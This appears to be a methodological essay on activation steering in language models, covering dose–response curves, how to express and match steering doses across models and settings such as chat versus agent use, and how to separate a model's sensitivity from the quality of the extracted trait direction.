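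If researchers can't extract a direction, they can't measure a dose–response curve. A flat curve, by contrast, means that they steered along a direction and the behavior didn't change. When gpt-oss refused to write the examples needed to extract an "evil" direction, the failure was not evidence about how the model would respond to steering. A direction extracted from a fine-tuned version did work in the original gpt-oss, raising its average evil score to as much as 61.6.

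That average came at the largest dose tested, so the curve may not have reached its upper plateau. The scores had a standard deviation of 44, close to the maximum of 49 possible for that average on a 0–100 scale. Most responses must therefore have been either very evil or hardly evil, so the share of evil responses would describe them better than the average score does.

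## Matching steering doses across models

A dose–response curve describes one model, so researchers comparing two models also need a rule for matching their doses. The most direct rule treats two doses as equivalent if they bring the models from their own unsteered rates to the same behavior rate on the same prompts.

### Equivalent doses

Suppose model A is sycophantic on 10 percent of the shared prompts without steering, and each unit of dose adds 1 to its log-odds. Model B starts at 30 percent, and each unit adds only 0.05, mostly because its activations are much larger. Both curves run from 0 to 100 percent. A reaches 50 percent at a dose of 2.2 and B reaches it at 17, so these doses are equivalent. Setting the two log-odds equal gives the conversion for every other rate:

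dose in B = 20 × (dose in A) − 27

Converting a dose in A to the matching dose in B takes an offset as well as a factor, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A dose of zero in A corresponds to −27 in B, because B has to be steered away from sycophancy to match A's unsteered rate. The ratio between the doses therefore changes with the target rate. B's dose is 7.7 times A's at a rate of 50 percent, but 11.8 times A's at 75 percent, where the doses are 39 and 3.3. A claim that B needs "eight times the dose" is incomplete without the target rate.

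Researchers could instead match the change in log-odds from each model's own baseline. In the example, 20 units in B always correspond to one unit in A. This version is better for comparing how sensitive the models are to steering, because their starting rates don't affect the match. But the two models still behave differently after equal changes, so the first version is still needed for questions about behavior.

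To find an equivalent dose, researchers can search for it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this for text quality. It runs a binary search over the steering coefficient to find where a judge's coherence score reaches 80, then interpolates between the closest results above and below. The same search works with a behavior rate as the target. On a logistic curve with slope *k*, a rate *p* estimated from *n* independent responses fixes the dose with a standard error of about

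1 / (*k*√(*np*(1 − *p*)))

With 200 responses, the standard error of the estimated dose for model A is 0.14 at a behavior rate of 50 percent and 0.32 at 95 percent. Matching is most precise near the middle of the dose-response curve.

A dose in one model may have no equivalent in another. If B's rate levels off at 40 percent, or its text becomes incoherent before the rate gets any higher, no dose in B matches a 50 percent rate in A. If the rate falls and then rises as the dose increases, several doses may give the same rate. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found such a curve when it steered a model to use software tools more eagerly. The model called no tool in 38 percent of scenarios without steering and in 58 percent at a dose of 2, but at a dose of 3 it called tools about four times per scenario.

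### Units for a dose

Searching for equivalent doses takes many judged responses, so most studies express doses in a unit that they hope is comparable across models. To see how much the unit matters, suppose the extracted trait vector has length 5 in A and 50 in B, and the residual norms are 40 and 200. These are the doses that bring each model to a 50 percent rate:

| Unit | One unit | A | B | B's dose divided by A's |
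|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient on a unit vector | One unit of activation length | 2.2 | 17 | 7.7 |
| Multiples of the extracted vector | The gap between the trait-avoiding and trait-showing means | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.8 |
| Share of the residual norm | The length of a typical activation | 5.5% | 8.5% | 1.5 |

B needs the larger dose in two of these units and the smaller dose in the other, though nothing about the models has changed.

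Raw coefficients are the least comparable across models because they depend directly on the size of a model's activations. Kelkar and colleagues allowed for this by trying coefficients of up to 5,000 in Gemma and up to 500 in Qwen. Within those ranges, they chose a separate coefficient for each vector, tuning on half of the questions and testing mostly on the other.

Setting the dose as a multiple of the extracted vector adjusts for the size of the activations, but the vector's length also depends on how consistent the contrast pairs were. *Persona Matters* added its mean-difference vectors without rescaling them and used a coefficient of 2.0 in every model "for comparability". The size of the intervention can still differ between models. Wu and colleagues extracted concept vectors from five Qwen3 models, with lengths ranging from 12 to 27 percent of the residual norm. With vectors like these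 and a coefficient of 2.0, the added vector's length would be 24 percent of the residual norm in one model and 54 percent in another.

The share of the residual norm adjusts for both the model's scale and the vector's length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used it to describe steering in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He first rescaled the vectors for seven behaviors, including sycophancy, to their average length *m* at each layer. A coefficient α then corresponds to a relative strength of

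η = |α| *m* / *r*

where *r* is the mean residual norm at that layer. Equal vector lengths make coefficients comparable within a layer, Raj notes, but not between layers or models, because *r* differs.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered a vision-language model's judgments of hazards with emotion vectors, argues against using the residual norm as the unit of dose. Its model had residual norms of about 244 to 391 and vectors of length 33 to 59, so a dose of one full norm would have been roughly seven times larger than any contrast in its data, and the paper predicts that such a dose would produce broken text. This is a good reason to start a sweep below one norm, but the norm can still serve as the unit, because a dose of 0.14 norms would have been about the same push as one extracted vector.

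Researchers who use the norm also have to specify which norm they mean. Wu and colleagues use a typical value for the layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the push to the norm of each token it steers. If a few very large entries make one token's activation ten times longer than usual, the per-token rule gives it ten times the usual push. Two studies could therefore both report a dose of "10 percent of the norm" but apply quite different pushes to such tokens.

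Researchers can also report the log of the ratio between two midpoint doses. The unit cancels when both midpoints come from the same model in two settings, since they are in the same activation units, but not when they come from different models. The log ratio of B's dose to A's is 2.0 in raw units, −0.26 in multiples of the vector and 0.43 in shares of the norm. The log ratio is therefore a good way to describe how one model's midpoint shifts, and researchers can compare those shifts across models, but it doesn't put the midpoints themselves in a common unit.

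### Matching on side effects

Another approach avoids dose units by comparing how much of the trait each model shows when steering has done the same amount of damage. *Steer Like the LLM* reports the trait score at a coherence of 80, whatever coefficient that takes. This compares the efficacy of steering across models but not its potency.

Raj limited the loss of accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For each behavior and limit, he chose the coefficient with the largest effect within that limit, then checked it on new questions. The behavioral effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of questions. The accuracy limits were less reliable. Only 37.5 percent of the settings chosen with the 1-point limit still had a clear effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions, compared with 72.7 percent for 3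 points and 76.8 percent for 5. The test requires the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, so some of the failures at 1 point probably reflect noise in the accuracy estimates. Matching models on a very small loss of accuracy therefore takes large test sets.

Equal harm on one test also doesn't guarantee equal harm elsewhere. Raj found that settings within the limit could still harm abilities that the three tests didn't cover.

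### An apparent rise with model size

Wu and colleagues showed how the choice of unit can affect a scientific conclusion. They tested whether larger models are easier to steer, using 17 models from five families with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered toward concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom, not traits. They built each direction by subtracting the mean activation for neutral sentences from the mean activation for sentences about the concept.

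They first steered every model with the raw vector, using the same coefficient and a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the target as the next token. This procedure is common but uncalibrated, so the same coefficient was a different fraction of the residual norm in each model, with no clear relation to size. The effect of steering rose steadily across the Qwen3 series from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which looked like an ability that emerges with size.

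The corrected procedure set the dose as a share of the residual norm and replaced the next-token probability with a contrast, such as the log-probability of words about Paris minus that of words about Tokyo. It also chose the layer and dose separately for each model, using some of the 24 concepts to make the choice and the rest to measure the effect. Steering still had a clear effect in every model, but the effect no longer rose significantly with model size. The estimated increase was 0.31 per doubling of parameters, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

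The choice of layer and dose alone made a large difference to how many concepts passed all of Wu and colleagues' tests. With the layer fixed two thirds of the way through each model and the dose fixed at one full norm, 50, 88, 25, 50 and 25 percent of concepts passed, in order from the smallest Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one. With the layer and dose chosen for each model, the shares were 71, 100, 79, 79 and 75 percent. The results at the fixed settings could therefore be mistaken for a collapse in larger models. Every model did best at a later layer than the fixed one, and the best dose varied between models even when measured as a share of the norm.

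Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the units, the readout, or the choice of layer and dose is enough to remove the trend. Their data support this for the readout. They compared all four combinations of raw or normalized units with fixed or chosen layers and doses, and found no significant trend in any of them. But all four used the corrected readout, so the comparison can't show what the other two corrections would do without it.

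The trend may also still exist even though it isn't significant. The corrected slope of +0.31 is larger than the slope with raw units and fixed settings, which was +0.22 with an interval starting at −0.02. The interval around +0.31 comes from resampling concepts, which leaves out variation between training runs. An ordinary regression on the five models' average effects gives nearly the same slope, with an interval of about −3.7 to +4.3. Five models are too few to show whether steerability rises, falls or stays the same with size, and Wu and colleagues describe the result as no detectable trend, not as evidence that there is none.

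The stronger result is that the same raw coefficient can amount to different interventions. This should also hold for traits, because it depends on the lengths of vectors and activations. The finding about size may not carry over, because a change in the log-probability of words about Paris is a very different measure from a judge's verdict on a whole response. Wu and colleagues also caution that pushes of equal relative size may not have equal effects.

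### Midpoints divided by the residual norm

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether residual norms put midpoint doses on a common scale. For this single-author preprint, an automated AI system wrote the preregistered plans, ran the experiments and scored the results, while Pinto set the research direction and reviewed the output. Some sweeps increased refusal and others decreased it. Six of the eight sweeps, covering five of the six models, passed a check that the steering direction still behaved differently from random directions at the midpoint dose.

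The largest of the six midpoints was 479 times the smallest in raw units. After Pinto divided each midpoint by its model's residual norm, the ratio fell to 21.7. The preregistered limit for calling the doses comparable was a ratio of 10, so the test failed. Without Gemma-3-12B, which Pinto added after choosing the original group, the ratio was 2.68.

Almost all of the drop from 479 to 21.7 comes from Gemma, whose midpoint was about 2,320 while the others were between 4.8 and 33. The other five midpoints differed by a factor of only 6.8 before normalization, already within the limit of 10. Gemma was therefore the only real test of the method, and the method failed on it. Even among the other five, the normalized midpoints differed by a factor of 2.68, so one sweep needed a push more than twice the relative size of another's to reach its midpoint. Dividing by the norm removes gross differences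 in scale, so it is a sensible way to choose the doses for a sweep. But it doesn't justify saying that a model with a midpoint of 10 percent is twice as easy to steer as one with a midpoint of 20 percent.

### From chat to agents

Pinto's main question was whether a dose that works in chat has the same effect when the model acts as an agent, working through a task in several steps and calling tools. Each model received about 200 requests as plain chat messages and again inside an agent format with instructions for reasoning and dummy tools. The model, the steering vector and the text of the request stayed the same. These are the midpoints for the sweeps that made models refuse more:

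| Model | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Agent ÷ chat | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | −0.48 |

The agent setting raised Llama's midpoint by a fifth, lowered Gemma's and the larger Qwen model's by more than a third, and hardly changed the smaller Qwen model's. Gemma's midpoint fell by 886 in raw units and the larger Qwen model's by 12.4, but measured by log ratios, the two falls were almost the same proportionally.

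The shifts also change the comparison between models. Qwen2.5-7B's midpoint is 6.8 times Llama's in chat but 3.5 times Llama's in the agent setting, so a table of equivalent doses built from chat prompts would be wrong by a factor of nearly two for agents. Changing the activation unit can't fix this, because rescaling either model's doses changes both ratios by the same factor.

Pinto tested several simple explanations for the midpoint shift, including changes in the residual norm and in how far a given coefficient moves the activations. Neither explains Llama's shift. The residual norm was 9 to 14 percent smaller in the agent setting in all five sweeps Pinto checked, so the same dose was a larger share of it and the midpoint should have been lower everywhere. Llama's midpoint should have fallen from 4.84 to about 4.3, but it rose to 5.85. Correcting for how far a given coefficient moves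 the activations in each setting made Llama's shift about twice as large.

The agent format may not account for all of the shift, because the chat version also had an instruction encouraging the model to comply, which the agent version lacked. The evidence for an upward shift comes only from Llama and depends on which doses are included in the fit. The 95 percent interval for the shift is 0.78 to 1.27 with all the doses, but −0.03 to 1.59 under a stricter rule that excludes the highest doses. The evidence that midpoints can fall is stronger because it comes from several models.

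One of the two excluded sweeps shows how a fitted midpoint can be misleading. In OLMo-2-7B, refusals in the agent setting rose to nearly 100 percent and then vanished at the next dose, where the text had broken down. The fitted curve followed this collapse and put the midpoint 20.4 units higher than in chat, although the observed rates crossed the halfway level 3.6 units lower than in chat. Had Pinto kept this sweep, this artifact would have been the largest upward shift in the study.

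### Why one dose is not enough

Researchers often summarize a comparison by the ratio of two effects at one dose. If steering raises a behavior by 40 points in chat and 20 points in the agent setting, the ratio is 0.5, and it seems natural to say that steering is half as strong for agents. But there are at least two ways to get this result. Here are three invented curves with a slope of 1 and a lower plateau of zero:

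| Dose | Chat: plateau 80%, midpoint 4 | Lower efficacy: plateau 40%, midpoint 4 | Lower potency: plateau 80%, midpoint 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 79% | 39% | 76% |

At a dose of 4, the two alternatives to chat show the same effect. At a dose of 8, the model with lower efficacy still shows half of chat's effect, while the one with lower potency shows almost all of it. A single ratio therefore can't determine both a plateau and a midpoint. The same limit applies when comparing two different models, and "the same dose" also has no agreed meaning for them.

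Pinto computed the ratio of agent to chat effects for five real sweeps, and in each it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. As the dose increased, the ratio rose from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama and fell from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal. At a high dose in each of these two sweeps, the ratios were 1.00 and 1.04, although the two midpoints had moved in opposite directions. High doses bring both the agent and chat settings close to their plateaus, so the ratio approaches 1 if the plateaus are similar, however far apart the midpoints are.

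The chat and agent plateaus agreed to within about 1 percentage point. A sideways shift of the curve fitted better than a change in its height in all five sweeps, and in four of the five when Pinto left out the highest doses. Most of the difference between the settings therefore seems to be in potency. But the curves also changed shape somewhat, so the size of the shift depends on whether one measures it at the midpoint or at some other rate.

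Predicting midpoint shifts without running a sweep would save researchers a great deal of work. Pinto tried to predict them from how strongly each model's outputs respond to a small push, measured before the model generates any text. This measurement had ranked the shifts of the first five models perfectly. Before running Gemma-3-12B, he registered the prediction that its midpoint would rise in the agent setting, and by more than Llama's relative to the doses used, but it fell by 38 percent. Because Gemma's activations are so large, the prediction relied on extrapolating thousands of times beyond the range of the earlier data. Pinto reports the prediction as refuted, and for now there is no validated substitute for sweeping each model in each setting.

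### From dose to character

Suppose a careful comparison finds that model A needs a smaller push than model B to become sycophantic half the time, in whatever unit one prefers. It is tempting to conclude that A is closer to being sycophantic by nature. The logistic curve shows why this doesn't follow. If the plateaus are 0 and 100 percent, one can write the log-odds at dose α as

*a* + *qg*α

Here *a* is the log-odds without steering. The gain *g* is how much the log-odds would rise per unit of push along the best possible direction for the trait, and *q* is the fraction of the push that actually goes along that direction, which is the cosine between it and the extracted one. The midpoint is then −*a*/(*qg*). Three different changes can halve it:

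| Model | Unsteered rate | Gain *g* | Fraction *q* | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12% | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Higher baseline | 27% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| More sensitive model | 12% | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Better-extracted direction | 12% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only a higher baseline means that the model is more sycophantic in ordinary use, and researchers can measure that without steering. In the two-answer test by Kelkar and colleagues, unsteered Qwen sided with the user more often than Gemma did, so reaching a rate between the two takes a negative dose for Qwen and a positive dose for Gemma. The signs of these doses add no information beyond the unsteered rates. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* avoids this confusion by reporting each trait's unsteered score separately from the change that steering produces.

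Greater sensitivity to steering is a real property of a model, but it isn't obviously a character trait. If the log-odds of sycophancy rise linearly with the steering dose, a more sensitive model is as easy to steer away from sycophancy as toward it, so it would be odd to call it more sycophantic. It might be more changeable, which could matter to anyone who plans to use steering as a safety measure. Whether user pressure also changes its answers more easily is a separate question.

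The last row is the most troublesome, because a better-extracted direction is not evidence about the model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* demonstrates this directly, using the same model throughout. It built steering vectors for ten concepts from examples with a natural mix of topics, then from an equal number of examples, about 90 percent of which came from one cluster of topics. With the second set, the average vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for the topic, so at most about half its length (√(1 − 0.85²) = 0.53) could represent anything other than the topic. A combined score for concept, fluency and relevance fell by 46 percent, from 0.565 to 0.306.

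Ordinary differences between datasets can matter too. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) changed only the dataset used to build a steering vector, and a score for how many prompts the vector could affect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranged from 0.67 to 0.96. But the extraction prompts Braun compared made little difference to how well the vectors steered. Extraction quality is therefore not always a problem, but researchers can't tell whether it is if they use only one direction per model.

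No sweep along a single direction can separate sensitivity from extraction quality, however many doses and prompts it includes, because the curve depends only on the product *qg*. The last two rows of the table, for example, have identical curves.

### A design that could separate the causes

To separate them, researchers need to vary the direction while the model stays the same. They could take four datasets of trait-showing and trait-avoiding examples and build a direction from each in both models. Suppose the midpoints, as a percentage of the residual norm, come out like this:

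| Dataset | A | B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 1.44 |

The average doses are 6 and 9, but the datasets vary so much that comparing the two columns directly gives a 95 percent interval from about −2 to 8 for the difference. Comparing the models dataset by dataset is far more precise. B needs about 1.5 times the dose on each dataset, with an interval from 1.33 to 1.69. If a bad dataset is equally bad for both models, its effect cancels in the ratio.

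That assumption might fail if, for example, no single direction captures the trait well in one of the models. Researchers can look for signs of this by reporting how well each direction separates new trait-showing examples from trait-avoiding ones. Braun found that steering tends to be more reliable when this separation is better. If the examples overlap much more in B than in A, poor extraction is a likely reason for B's higher midpoint. If extraction is the cause, searching equally hard for the best direction in each model, on prompts kept apart from the final test, would also narrow the gap between the midpoints. Neither step proves that either model's direction is the best possible, so some doubt about *q* will remain.

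Baselines are easier to deal with, because researchers can estimate *a* from unsteered responses and compare the models by their gain in log-odds per unit of dose. They can then check the method by changing the baseline with a system prompt that makes the model somewhat more or less agreeable. If the method works, the estimate of *a* should change and the gain should stay about the same. If the gain changes too, the straight-line formula is too simple for that model, and a difference in gain between two models with different baselines could have the same explanation.

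The topic experiment suggests a similar check for extraction. Researchers could deliberately spoil one of the extraction datasets and confirm that the analysis traces the higher midpoint to the resulting direction. If they would instead conclude that the model is less sensitive, they can't trust the analysis when the real cause is unknown.

The design also needs controls for general disruption, since a fragile model may reach a 50 percent rate sooner under almost any push. Raj compared trait directions with random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions scaled to change the model's word probabilities on unrelated text as much as the trait direction does. That change is usually measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Matching on disruption is stricter than matching on length, because a random push of the same length may barely affect the output. Raj's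 trait directions clearly outperformed all three controls. A comparison of two models would need to check whether the margin is similar in both.

With two models, four datasets, seven doses and 200 prompts, the main sweeps take 11,200 responses. Adding one control for each direction doubles that, and repeating everything in an agent setting doubles it again, to 44,800. That is feasible for models of the size most of these studies used, but the results would support conclusions only about those two models. A claim about model size or model families would need many more models, probably with fewer doses for each.

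Even a clean estimate of sensitivity would only describe how a model responds when researchers add vectors to its activations, which chatbot users never do. To test whether sensitivity also reflects character, researchers could measure how much each model's sycophancy rises when users argue, plead or claim expertise, and check whether it rises more in the models that are more sensitive to steering.
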